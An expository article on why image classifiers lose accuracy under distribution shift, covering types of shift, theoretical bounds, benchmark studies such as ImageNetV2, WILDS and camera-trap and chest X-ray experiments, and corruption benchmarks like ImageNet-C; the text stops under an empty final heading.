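# Distribution shift: why neural classifiers lose accuracy on data unlike their training data

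## What distribution shift is and how it lowers accuracy

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution a model's training data comes from and the distribution of the data it is later tested or used on. Most experiments on it concern image classification, in which a program assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. Such a program can correctly classify nearly every picture in a standard test and still misclassify pictures taken at night, in fog or with another camera. *AUGMIX* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a training method of the same name, cites a rise in error from 22% to 64% when corrupted photographs replace the ordinary test photographs.

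### How a classifier is built and tested

A neural classifier is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. It takes an image as a grid of pixel values and computes a score for each class, and the class with the highest score is its prediction. It is trained on images that people have already labeled correctly. For each image, a loss function computes a number from the prediction and the correct label, and this number is large when the correct class got a low score. The training program computes the average loss on a small batch of images, calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce that loss, moves all the weights slightly in those directions, and repeats the process with the next batch. This procedure uses only images in the training set.

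Most of the classifiers in the older experiments are convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter and often 3 by 3, across the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position, so the filter can respond to an edge or a patch of fur wherever it occurs. Later layers repeat this on the output of earlier ones, so each of their values depends on a wider area of the image. The last layer turns the result into class scores.

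Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in 10 classes, each only 32 by 32 pixels. ImageNet has about 1.2 million larger images in 1,000 classes. According to *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019), the makers of CIFAR-10 took images from a larger collection called Tiny Images and paid students to label them, while the ImageNet project searched the photo site Flickr and hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Most papers report ImageNet accuracy on its validation images, which in practice serve as the test set. So "the ImageNet distribution" roughly means images that Flickr users had uploaded by the late 2000s, that certain search queries returned, and that certain workers approved.

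### Two risks

Write $P$ for the distribution of images $x$ and labels $y$ behind the training data, and $Q$ for the distribution in the place of use. The risk of a classifier $f$ is its expected loss $\ell$, and there is one risk for each distribution:

$$R_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,\ell(f(x),y) \qquad\qquad R_Q(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,\ell(f(x),y)$$

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. Nobody can compute $R_P$ exactly without having the whole of $P$, so training instead minimises the empirical risk, which is the average loss over the $n$ training examples. That average underestimates $R_P$ because training fitted the network's weights to those examples, so researchers hold back a test set to estimate the risk. With 10,000 test images, the sampling error is small. Recht and colleagues put the 95% confidence interval at no more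 than one percentage point either way.

A test score is therefore a good estimate of $R_P$, provided that nobody has tuned the network on the test set. It is an estimate of $R_Q$ only if $Q$ matches $P$. This matching-distribution assumption, as Recht and colleagues point out, underlies essentially all empirical evaluation in machine learning. They also give a way to separate shift from the other reasons why a classifier might do worse on a new test set $S'$ than on an old one $S$. With $L$ for the error rate,

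$$L_S-L_{S'}=(L_S-L_P)+(L_P-L_Q)+(L_Q-L_{S'})$$

The first bracket is the effect of years of tuning on the old test set, the second is distribution shift, and the third is random sampling error.

Without further assumptions, the middle bracket can be arbitrarily large. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the extreme case, in which the pictures of cats and dogs stay the same but every label flips. A classifier with 1% error under $P$ then has 99% error under $Q$. A milder, less far-fetched case causes the same problem. Suppose that $Q$ includes night scenes and $P$ has none. Two networks could agree on every daytime picture and disagree on every night one, and they would have the same $R_P$.

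A little algebra locates the problem. If $p$ and $q$ are the two densities, and $P$ covers everything that $Q$ can produce, then

$$R_Q(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left(\frac{q(x,y)}{p(x,y)}\,\ell(f(x),y)\right)\le M\,R_P(f)$$

where $M$ is the largest value of the ratio $q/p$. (Importance weighting, one of the remedies for shift, multiplies the training losses by this ratio.) When $M$ is 4, a 2% error under $P$ guarantees at most 8% under $Q$. For the night scenes $p$ is zero, the ratio is infinite, and the guarantee is gone.

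### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

The joint distribution of images and labels splits into two factors in two equivalent ways:

$$P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)=P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$$

The three standard kinds of shift each change one factor and keep its partner fixed.

In **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs changes, so $Q(x)\neq P(x)$, but the labelling rule stays the same, so $Q(y\mid x)=P(y\mid x)$. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and tested on cartoons, where a cartoon cat still has the label "cat". Accuracy falls because the training loss constrained the network's output on photographs but not on cartoons. A network that had learned $P(y\mid x)$ correctly for all inputs would need no correction, so the loss of accuracy comes from a poor fit where training data were sparse or absent.

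In **label shift**, the classes change in frequency but each class looks as it did before: $Q(y)\neq P(y)$ while $Q(x\mid y)=P(x\mid y)$. For example, a classifier trained on equal numbers of cat and dog photos might be used at a kennel, where most photos show dogs. Label shift is tractable because the classifier's accuracy within each class stays the same, as Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) prove in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. The classifier's prediction depends on the true class only through the image, and the images within each class keep their distribution.

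Overall accuracy can still move a long way. Take an invented classifier that is right on 95% of the images in class A and 70% of those in class B:

- With 80% of images from A and 20% from B, accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%.
- With 20% from A and 80% from B, accuracy is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 70% = 75%.

The model has not changed, but its error has risen from 10% to 25%. This is within the ratio argument's limit of 40%, which is the original 10% error multiplied by the largest ratio of new to old class frequency, 0.8/0.2 = 4.

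The arithmetic leaves out a second source of error. A classifier trained where A was common tends to label an ambiguous picture A, which is often wrong under the new mix. Lipton and colleagues imagine a pneumonia detector trained on chest X-rays, 0.1% of them from patients with the disease. One week in January, it flags 5% of patients. They suspect the true rate is even higher, because the detector's training reflected the old rate.

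In **concept shift**, the labelling rule itself changes, so $Q(y\mid x)\neq P(y\mid x)$. In the pure case, the input distribution stays the same, $Q(x)=P(x)$. For example, if a network classifies photographs of clothes as fashionable or unfashionable, the correct label for the same photograph of a jacket may be different ten years later. Better image recognition does not help, because the network needs new labels to learn the changed rule.

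Real shifts often combine these kinds. For example, a hospital with a new scanner probably also has different patients. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) notes that, under its assumptions, a developer cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift using the data alone. The developer then has to decide using knowledge of how the data arise. Terminology also varies. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) uses "concept shift" for the appearance of entirely new classes, which is a different problem.

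Noise, blur and fog are conventionally counted as covariate shift, on the assumption that a corrupted image keeps the label of the clean one. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) state this assumption explicitly in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. It is plainly right for mild blur, but it is a stipulation when fog is so thick that the object has vanished. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that $P(y\mid x)$ has no determinate value where $P$ puts no probability, so the question of whether the labelling rule stayed the same there has no answer. Their own definition compares the labels of neighbouring images from the two distributions, which can be estimated from samples. In the image experiments, people's judgement of what the picture shows serves the same purpose less formally.

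### The Ben-David bound

If low risk under $P$ guarantees nothing by itself, perhaps low risk plus some measure of the distance between $P$ and $Q$ would. The best-known result of this type comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It concerns classifiers with two classes. Let $H$ be the set of classifiers from which training may choose. Then for every $h$ in $H$,

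$$R_Q(h)\;\le\;R_P(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{H\Delta H}(P,Q)+\lambda$$

In words, the error on the target distribution is at most the error on the source distribution, plus a divergence between the two, plus the error of the best joint classifier. That last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest value of $R_P(h')+R_Q(h')$ that any single $h'$ in $H$ can reach. The divergence is

$$d_{H\Delta H}(P,Q)=2\sup_{h,h'\in H}\left|\Pr_P(h\neq h')-\Pr_Q(h\neq h')\right|$$

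To find it, one searches for the two classifiers whose rate of disagreement differs most between the distributions.

The proof compares $h$ with the best joint classifier, $h^*$. The error of $h$ under $Q$ is at most the error of $h^*$ under $Q$ plus the rate at which the two disagree under $Q$. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate under $P$ by at most half the divergence. They can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate under $P$ is at most the sum of their errors under $P$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

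The bound is useful for showing what has to go right. Some classifier must do well on both distributions, and the two must not differ in ways that matter to classifiers in $H$. But the bound is nearly useless for predicting how much accuracy a particular neural network will lose. Suppose that $H$ contains one classifier that always answers 0 and another that answers 1 exactly when the picture is blurred. They agree on every sharp picture and disagree on every blurred one, so half the divergence is 1, and the bound allows an error of 100% or more, whether the blur actually lowers accuracy by two points or sixty. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, add that the bound covers every classifier in $H$ when a developer cares about one, and that it allows for labels chosen to be as damaging as possible. They remark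 that if true labels were like that, test accuracy would be exactly 0%.

The bound is also hard to estimate, because $\lambda$ depends on labels from $Q$, which the developer usually lacks. The version for finite samples adds a penalty that grows with the capacity of $H$, measured by its VC dimension (the largest number of points that classifiers in $H$ can label in every possible way). In a hypothetical but ordinary case, with a VC dimension of one million and 50,000 unlabelled images from each distribution, the penalty alone is about 86, though an error rate cannot exceed 1.

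Rosenfeld and Garg get tighter bounds on the error by training a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the first on source images and disagree with it on target images. They assume that the first classifier's error rises no more from source to target than its disagreement with the critic does. In tests on 11 vision datasets, excluding networks trained to make the two distributions indistinguishable, one version of their bound held in 98.9% of cases and differed from the true error by 15 percentage points on average. A method that only estimates the error was off by less than 7 points, but its estimate was too low 70% of the time. Marchant, Cullen and Liu (2025) later proved, in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, that the training objectives then in use for the critic can fail to find the largest disagreement, and a critic that disagrees too little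 makes the bound too low. The dependable way to measure the drop in accuracy for a given network and shift is still to collect labelled images and count the mistakes.

### Foreseen corruptions, unforeseen ones and adversarial changes

In this literature, a corruption is a change to an image that leaves its correct label the same and isn't designed to fool the classifier. Developers can anticipate some corruptions. Those building a camera system for cars know to expect rain, fog and motion blur, and can add such images to the training set. Those images then belong to $P$, so rain alone is no longer a shift. Other corruptions are ones developers don't anticipate. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, give the example of new Instagram filters, which people cope with at first sight. They therefore designed their benchmark,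 ImageNet-C, for networks that have not trained on its corruptions. A good score after training on the same corruptions would show only that the developer had anticipated them.

They define corruption robustness as an average. Let $C$ be a set of corruptions $c$, each with a probability that approximates how often it occurs in the world. Then

$$\text{corruption robustness}=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\,\Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)$$

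A network's robustness depends on how likely each condition is where the network is used. A network that fails only in snow is less robust in Oslo than in Lagos, but a benchmark has to use one mix of conditions for all users.

Adversarial robustness is a worst case. Here an opponent who knows the classifier may add to each image any change $\delta$ whose size is at most a small budget $b$, and the image counts as correct only if no such change causes an error:

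$$\text{adversarial robustness}=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \lVert\delta\rVert_p\le b\big)$$

Hendrycks and Dietterich put the minimum over $\delta$ outside the probability, which read literally means that all images share one change. Attacks on classifiers usually test the form above, which allows a separate change for each image. Ford and colleagues express it geometrically, as the probability that a random clean image lies further than the budget from the nearest point that the classifier gets wrong.

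Corruption robustness and adversarial robustness can differ greatly for the same classifier. Ford and colleagues give an example with a linear classifier and images of CIFAR-10's size, which have 3,072 pixel values. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per value moves an image a distance of about 5.54, and the classifier gets 1% of these noisy copies wrong. The nearest misclassified image is then only about 0.23 from the original. On that image, corruption robustness to this noise is 99%, but an opponent who can move the image a distance of 0.24 can always cause an error.

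## Shifts that classifiers meet in deployment

Corruptions and adversarial changes alter existing test images. A classifier in use more often receives unaltered images that differ from its training images in who took them, where, when or with what equipment. Researchers call these differences natural shifts. They are harder to study than corruptions because several things usually change at once. The new images may also be more difficult, so that even a classifier trained on similar images would do worse on them.

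### A new sample collected by the same recipe

The mildest shift comes from repeating the collection of a test set as exactly as possible. Recht and colleagues did this for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 in 2019. For ImageNet, they searched Flickr again for pictures uploaded at about the same time as the originals. Workers on Mechanical Turk then saw grids of 48 candidates with the definition of a class and picked out the pictures that belonged to it. At least ten workers saw each picture, and the share who picked it is its selection frequency. Each grid also contained some original validation images, so the team could measure selection frequencies for the old set and choose ten new images per class to match their distribution. These 10,000 images are the main version of ImageNetV2.

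"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" (2019) tested existing classifiers on new images collected by closely following the original ImageNet procedure, and every classifier did worse on them. The best one, from 2018, fell from 82.9% to 72.2% accuracy, a loss the paper equates to about five years of progress in the field. On 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images, widely used networks lost about 8 percentage points, though the best lost only 3.

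Random sampling error could explain about one point of this. Years of tuning on the old test images could have explained more, but then the newest classifiers, with the most tuning behind them, should have lost the most. They lost slightly less than the older ones, and the ranking hardly changed. (As the team concedes, tuning might still have cost every classifier the same amount.) That left distribution shift, and the team could produce more or less of it at will by choosing differently from the same pool of Flickr pictures:

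| Test set | Rule for choosing images | Mean selection frequency | Mean change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | Same spread of frequencies as the original | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Threshold0.7 | Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| TopImages | The ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The labels in all three sets are correct, since the researchers checked them by hand. Accuracy still varies by 14 points depending on how readily people picked the images. Recht and colleagues concluded that classifiers generalise poorly to slightly harder pictures.

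### The dispute over ImageNetV2

But the original images had a mean selection frequency of 0.71 in the same experiment, so the matched set, at 0.73, should have been no harder. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop in accuracy to the matching.

With ten workers per picture, a measured selection frequency is only a noisy estimate of the true one. The problem is like matching two piles of coins, one whose coins always land heads and one whose coins are fair. If we flip every coin ten times and keep only the fair coins that land heads each time, their head counts match those of the first pile exactly, but only about half of them will land heads on the next flip.

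The Flickr candidates resemble the fair coins. Many of them show the class poorly or not at all, so a candidate with a measured frequency of 0.75 is probably a less clear picture that got lucky votes. An ImageNet picture has already passed a filter for clarity, so with the same measurement it is more likely to be a clear picture that got unlucky ones. In symbols, with $s$ for the true frequency and $\hat s$ for the measured one,

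$$p_i(s\mid \hat s)=\frac{p_i(s)\,p(\hat s\mid s)}{p_i(\hat s)}$$

The noise term $p(\hat s\mid s)$ is the same for both sources $i$, but the starting distribution $p_i(s)$ is not.

A simplified model gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose the true frequencies follow a Beta$(\alpha,\beta)$ distribution on Flickr and a Beta$(\alpha+1,\beta)$ distribution, which leans higher, in ImageNet. (Beta distributions are a flexible family for quantities between 0 and 1.) If $n$ workers judge each picture, the true frequencies in the "matched" set follow

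$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{ImageNet}}(s)+\frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{Flickr}}(s)$$

With $\alpha=\beta=2$ and ten workers, the second weight is 4/14, so in effect 29% of the set has the quality of unfiltered Flickr pictures. The weight shrinks as more workers judge each picture but never reaches zero.

To test this on the real images, Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 workers. The mean selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, so people also found the new set harder. Engstrom's team then found the same bias in the data Recht's team had collected. When they repeated the matching with five workers per image instead of ten, the accuracy gap grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected with more noise.

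The last step was to estimate accuracy if the new images had the same true selection frequencies as the old. Reweighting the new images by the 40-worker measurements reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7, but those measurements are still noisy. A standard correction called the jackknife, which estimates bias by leaving out one worker at a time, reduced the drop to 4.6 points. A full statistical model of the noise gave 3.6, plus or minus 1.5. The remaining drop could come from tuning, from some other difference between the pictures, or from bias that the model leaves out. For example, the workers of 2019 may have applied slightly different criteria from those who built ImageNet. In that case, the old images had passed both sets of criteria, while the new ones had passed only the later set.

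The two teams agree that classifiers lose accuracy on pictures that people recognise less readily. They disagree about how much accuracy classifiers lose on equally clear pictures. The later estimate of that loss is better because it uses four times as many judgements per picture and accounts for their noise. ImageNetV2 is therefore a real covariate shift, since each class keeps the same share of the images, and it lowers accuracy by about 12 points. However, it is weak evidence that a faithful repeat of a test set would lower accuracy by nearly that much. Any change in the workers' criteria would add a little concept shift.

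### Unusual viewpoints and backgrounds

Flickr users mostly photograph chairs upright, from the front, and in rooms where chairs are usually found. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) collected photographs with random backgrounds, object rotations and camera viewpoints. They wanted to control for these factors, as scientists control for confounders in experiments, so that no classifier could succeed by exploiting an object's usual setting. TechTalks' *Why computer vision algorithms need new benchmarks* (2019) notes that ObjectNet has no training set. Its creators argued that collecting training and test sets separately helps to avoid correlations between them that large models can use but people cannot see.

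Classifiers of the time did 40–45% worse on ObjectNet than on other benchmarks, while people generally had no trouble with its pictures. An overturned chair is still labeled "chair", so the shift is close to pure covariate shift.

*Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) argues that part of the loss arose because classifiers trained on single objects had to label whole scenes that often contain several. It drew a box around the target object in the 18,574 images from the 113 classes that also occur in ImageNet, and gave the classifier only the contents of the box. This recovered about 10–15% of the lost performance. Most of the drop remained, which supports the original explanation.

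### New places

Ecologists count animals with camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement. Their images are useful for testing classifiers on new locations because no photographer chooses the scene and the background at each site hardly changes. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used 57,868 images of 15 kinds of animal from 20 sites in the American Southwest. They trained a network on images from ten sites, then tested it on images taken at those sites on other days and on images from nine new sites. The error rate was 19.06% at the familiar sites and 41.04% at the new ones.

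The paper considers label shift an unlikely cause of the loss, because the region and species stayed the same and the overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets. It attributes the loss to new backgrounds and lighting, and to the network's weaker handling of difficulties such as blur and partly hidden animals at sites it had not trained on. Cropping each picture to the animal reduced the error rate to 8.14% at the training sites and 19.56% at new sites. Removing most of the background therefore halved the gap in percentage points, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at new sites.

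Using all the available images from each old site instead of half of them raised accuracy on cropped pictures from new sites only from 83.0% to 83.4%. A species needed an estimated 500 training examples to reach a given error rate at familiar sites, and 10,000 to reach the same rate at new ones. Networks that only had to locate an animal, without identifying its species, lost much less, with average precision falling from about 77% to 71%.

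A move to another region is a bigger change. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, report that accuracy there sometimes collapses, both because the backgrounds are new and because some species never appeared in training. The first cause is covariate shift. The second fits none of the three standard kinds of shift, because the correct species is not among the classifier's possible outputs. Even within a single region, the mix of species differs from camera to camera, so a user with one camera also faces label shift that an average over nine sites hides.

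### New hospitals and scanners

Developers usually train medical classifiers on images from a few hospitals and then deploy them at others. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

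A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together scored 0.931 on new patients from those two sources and 0.815 on patients from Indiana. The study attributed the drop to a difference in how common pneumonia was at the two training sources. It appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of those from NIH, so the source of an X-ray was a strong clue to the diagnosis. A rule that used only the hospital scored 0.861 on the combined test set.

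A network trained only to tell the hospitals apart correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right, but most other regions were also enough to identify the hospital. Another network separated Mount Sinai's emergency patients from its ward patients without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and their pneumonia rates also differed.

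To show that the difference in disease rates mattered, Zech and colleagues built artificial training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH. In every set 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only the split between the two sources varied. When the rate was 5% at both, AUC was 0.739 on the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, AUC was 0.899 on the training hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. The imbalance raised AUC in the usual kind of test, on the training hospitals, and apparently lowered it in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia.

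The headline fall from 0.931 to 0.815 also needs care, because in Indiana the jointly trained network mainly lost the advantage of telling a high-risk hospital from a low-risk one. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone, so it ranked Indiana's patients about as well as it ranked patients within either of its own hospitals. Networks trained at a single source give a cleaner comparison. One trained at Mount Sinai scored 0.802 there and 0.717 at NIH. Another trained at NIH scored 0.750 there and 0.695 at Mount Sinai. Neither did significantly worse in Indiana.

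All three kinds of shift are present here. The equipment and patients differed, which changes the images, and so did the frequency of disease. The labels also followed different rules. The program that labelled Mount Sinai's images counted pneumonia as present even when a radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two sources used. The same X-ray could therefore have had different "correct" labels at different hospitals, which is concept shift.

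### Measuring real shifts: WILDS

These studies chose their own tasks, networks and comparisons. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020; published at a conference in 2021) combines ten datasets with real shifts into one benchmark, with fixed divisions into training and test data. Five contain photographs, microscope pictures or satellite images that a network must classify or measure. In a sixth, the network must find heads of wheat in photographs of fields, and the other four contain text, computer code or molecules. The benchmark records each example's domain, such as the hospital, camera or year it came from.

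The benchmark also took care in choosing the baseline for measuring a drop in accuracy. Most studies compare accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution with accuracy on shifted data. Koh and colleagues use the wheat task to show why that can mislead. A network trained on European fields may do worse on North American ones because the wheat there grows more densely, which makes the heads harder for any network to find. A better comparison tests two networks on the same images from the new distribution, one trained only on the original distribution and the other on a mixture that includes some images from the new one. If the second network does well, the test images are not too hard in themselves.

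This requires labelled training images from the new distribution, and several of the datasets have too few. For those datasets, the benchmark uses a held-out set from the training distribution instead. Every dataset also has a separate validation set with its own shift, so developers don't have to tune on the final test set.

In Camelyon17, one of the ten, the task is to tell whether a small patch of lymph-node tissue contains tumour. The patches come from five hospitals. Accuracy was 93.2% on the training hospitals and 70.3% at a hospital the network had not seen. Half of the patches in each set show tumour, which rules out label shift. Earlier research on similar images suggests that the main cause is differences in how hospitals stain their slides. When the team retrained the same network, its accuracy at the new hospital varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points, so a single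 test at one new hospital is a poor guide to how much accuracy is lost.

Koh and colleagues included datasets in WILDS only if the shift caused a large drop in performance, so WILDS can't be used to estimate how often a change of place or hospital lowers performance. They also list several real shifts that they left out because performance did not drop appreciably, including a change of location in object recognition for self-driving cars.

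### Changing class frequencies and drift over time

The pneumonia study also shows what a change in class frequency does to the user of a classifier. The researchers set each network's alarm threshold to catch 95% of pneumonia cases. Of the Mount Sinai patients whom the Mount Sinai network then flagged, 48.2% had pneumonia. In Indiana the figure was 1.1%. Almost all of this fall follows from the rarity of the disease. If the network had kept its Mount Sinai error rates, flagging 95% of patients with pneumonia and 56.8% of those without, and only the frequency had dropped to 1%, then the share of correct alarms would have been

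$$\frac{0.01\times0.95}{0.01\times0.95+0.99\times0.568}\approx 1.7\%$$

This effect does not change AUC, which measures how often the classifier scores a patient with the disease above one without it, regardless of how common the disease is. A hospital that relies on AUC alone can therefore miss a pure label shift that makes nearly every alarm false.

Class frequencies and the appearance of images often change together. In the camera-trap study, Beery and colleagues alternated days between training and testing because the vegetation and the mix of animals both changed with the seasons, which made the test harder when the data were split at a single date.

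Drift can also lower accuracy at a single hospital. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) tested a network that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays from one institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on patients from the first dataset, which ran from February 2020 to February 2021, and 0.67 on 5,893 patients from a second dataset, which ran to January 2022. The dates overlap, so time is not the only possible explanation for the drop. The researchers retrained and fine-tuned the network on the later patients. They also re-split the first dataset 200 times, which shows how much a score depends on which patients are in the training set. An earlier study of the same task, *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs* (Shenouda, Flerlage and colleagues, 2023), also considered imaging settings, clinical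 factors and patients' demographics, any of which can change within one hospital.

In FMoW, another WILDS dataset, a network classifies satellite images into 62 types of building or land use. It is trained on images from before 2013, tested on images from 2016 or later, and scored by its accuracy in the world region where it does worst. A network trained only on the old images scored 32.3%, and one also trained on recent images scored 48.6%. Both were tested on the same images, so the 16.3-point gap is not due to harder images. Koh and colleagues identify new infrastructure as a source of the shift. It would change how places look and probably how common each type is, so covariate and label shift are mixed.

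### Groups that are rare in training

A classifier can also fail on images of a kind that it did see in training, if it saw few of them. Suppose the training data are a mixture of groups $d$ with shares $q_d$, and that a user cares about one group alone:

$$P=\sum_d q_d\,P_d \qquad\qquad Q=P_k$$

The error on group $k$ can be as much as $1/q_k$ times the average error, by the ratio argument in the first section. If a group makes up 5% of the data, a classifier with an average error of 4% could be wrong on 80% of that group and right on everything else.

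FMoW contains far fewer images from Africa than from the Americas. Koh and colleagues report one network whose accuracy was 55.3% in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa. The shortage of African images is a plausible cause, but buildings may also be harder to identify in one region than in the other, and both figures include the effect of time.

The benchmark's clearest case is CivilComments, a dataset of online comments that a classifier must label as toxic or not. The comments are grouped by the identities they mention, such as Muslims, women or Black people. Average accuracy was 92.2%, but accuracy on the worst combination of group and label was 56.0%. Previous research had found that such classifiers associate certain identities with toxicity, and so misjudge harmless comments that mention them. The labelling rule is the same for every group, and all the groups appear in training. Only the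 weight on each group changes, so this is covariate shift, usually with some label shift when toxic comments are more common in some groups than in others.

### Recent evidence and the limits of corruption tests

The losses reported above come from studies published between 2018 and 2024. More recent work still treats the same changes as unsolved but gives less direct evidence of how large they are in deployment. *WildIng* (2026) pairs wildlife camera-trap pictures from the African savanna with pictures from the deserts and woodland of the American Southwest. One dataset has 46 classes and the other has 16, so the animals differ as well as the scenery.

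*Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2025) attributes shift between medical institutions to differences in imaging equipment, demographics and scanning protocols. It cites an older review of 516 studies of diagnostic AI, fewer than 6% of which had tested their system on outside data. The paper's own experiments use X-rays, mammograms and ultrasound, but they create the shift by digitally changing the contrast of existing images. Some of these changes are realistic, since pressing an ultrasound probe too hard can lower the contrast, but they only imitate the shift a classifier would meet at a new clinic.

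These results do not show which shift now reduces the performance of deployed classifiers the most. The older figures cannot be ranked either, because a fall in AUC, an increase in error over 15 kinds of animal and a drop in accuracy in the worst region are on different scales.

Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) argue in *CNS-Bench* that simple corruptions often miss the changes that occur outside the laboratory. To get closer to real conditions, they used a text-to-image model to make pictures of ImageNet classes and then gradually increase one condition, such as snow that builds up from a light fall until it covers the object. They tested more than 40 classifiers on 14 such changes, and the ranking of the classifiers varied with the type of change and its strength. A developer who tests one condition at one strength may therefore choose the wrong network for other conditions or strengths.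 The generator sometimes lost the object altogether, so the team built a filter to remove those pictures.

Corruption tests leave out many of the problems found in camera-trap images. Beery and colleagues list six difficulties in theirs: poor light, motion blur, small or distant animals, animals hidden behind bushes, camouflage, and animals so close that only part of the body is visible. A program can imitate the first two by editing an existing photograph. It cannot easily turn a bobcat round or put it in front of a different hillside, and it does not change how common bobcats are. Adding noise and blur also does not reproduce the link between hospital and disease that misled the pneumonia network. Koh and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which networks that withstood corruptions still failed on shifts between datasets. The advantage of corruption tests is that the photograph, the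 object and the label all stay the same, so any loss of accuracy is due to the corruption, and the researcher can set its strength.

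## Measuring accuracy under image corruptions

A corruption test alters existing labeled images, so it needs no new photographs or labels. Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruptions, each at five severities, to the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, which gives 75 altered copies of the set. They made CIFAR-10-C the same way from the CIFAR-10 test images.

### The corruptions and the training rule

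| Family | Corruptions in the test | Extra corruption for validation |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturation |

Most of these corruptions imitate effects found in real photographs. Gaussian noise appears in poor light, and shot noise arises because light comes in discrete units. Bit errors can cause impulse noise, which scatters wrongly coloured pixels across the image. Motion blur occurs when the camera moves quickly, and zoom blur when it moves quickly towards the object. An elastic transformation stretches or contracts small regions of the image. The severities range, in Hendrycks and Dietterich's words, "from negligible to pulverizing". Where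 possible, the corruptions also vary at random within each severity, so each image gets its own fog cloud.

The rule against training on the test corruptions allows training on ImageNet and any other dataset. It also allows ordinary cropping and mirroring, as well as distortions outside the test, such as uniform noise. Anyone who breaks the rule should say so clearly. Developers still need some corrupted images for choosing settings, and the four extra corruptions serve that purpose.

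Applying the rule takes some judgement, because image operations with different names can have much the same effect. When Hendrycks and colleagues developed AugMix, they took a list of operations from an earlier training method and removed the changes to contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness, which might overlap with the test corruptions. For the same reason, when they tested a rival method that adds Gaussian noise to part of each training image, they used uniform noise instead.

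### ImageNet-P and unstable predictions

A companion dataset, ImageNet-P, tests whether a network's prediction stays the same when the image barely changes. It turns each validation image into short sequences of more than 30 frames. In one sequence the picture slides sideways a pixel at a time, and in others it slowly brightens, tilts or changes size. There are ten such perturbations. For $m$ sequences of $n$ frames, the flip probability is the share of neighbouring frames that get different predictions:

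$$\text{FP}=\frac{1}{m(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=2}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x^{(i)}_j)\neq f(x^{(i)}_{j-1})\big]$$

Noisy frames have no natural order, so for noise the formula compares each frame with the clean first one. ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, had a flip probability of 15.6% when the picture gradually changed size, which is an average of 4.7 prediction changes over 31 frames.

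The formula does not use the correct label, so a network that gave the same answer to every image would get a perfect score of zero. Real networks can also rank differently on stability and accuracy. VGG-19, an older design, made more errors than ResNet-18 on ImageNet-C but changed its predictions less often on ImageNet-P.

### Corruption error, mCE and relative mCE

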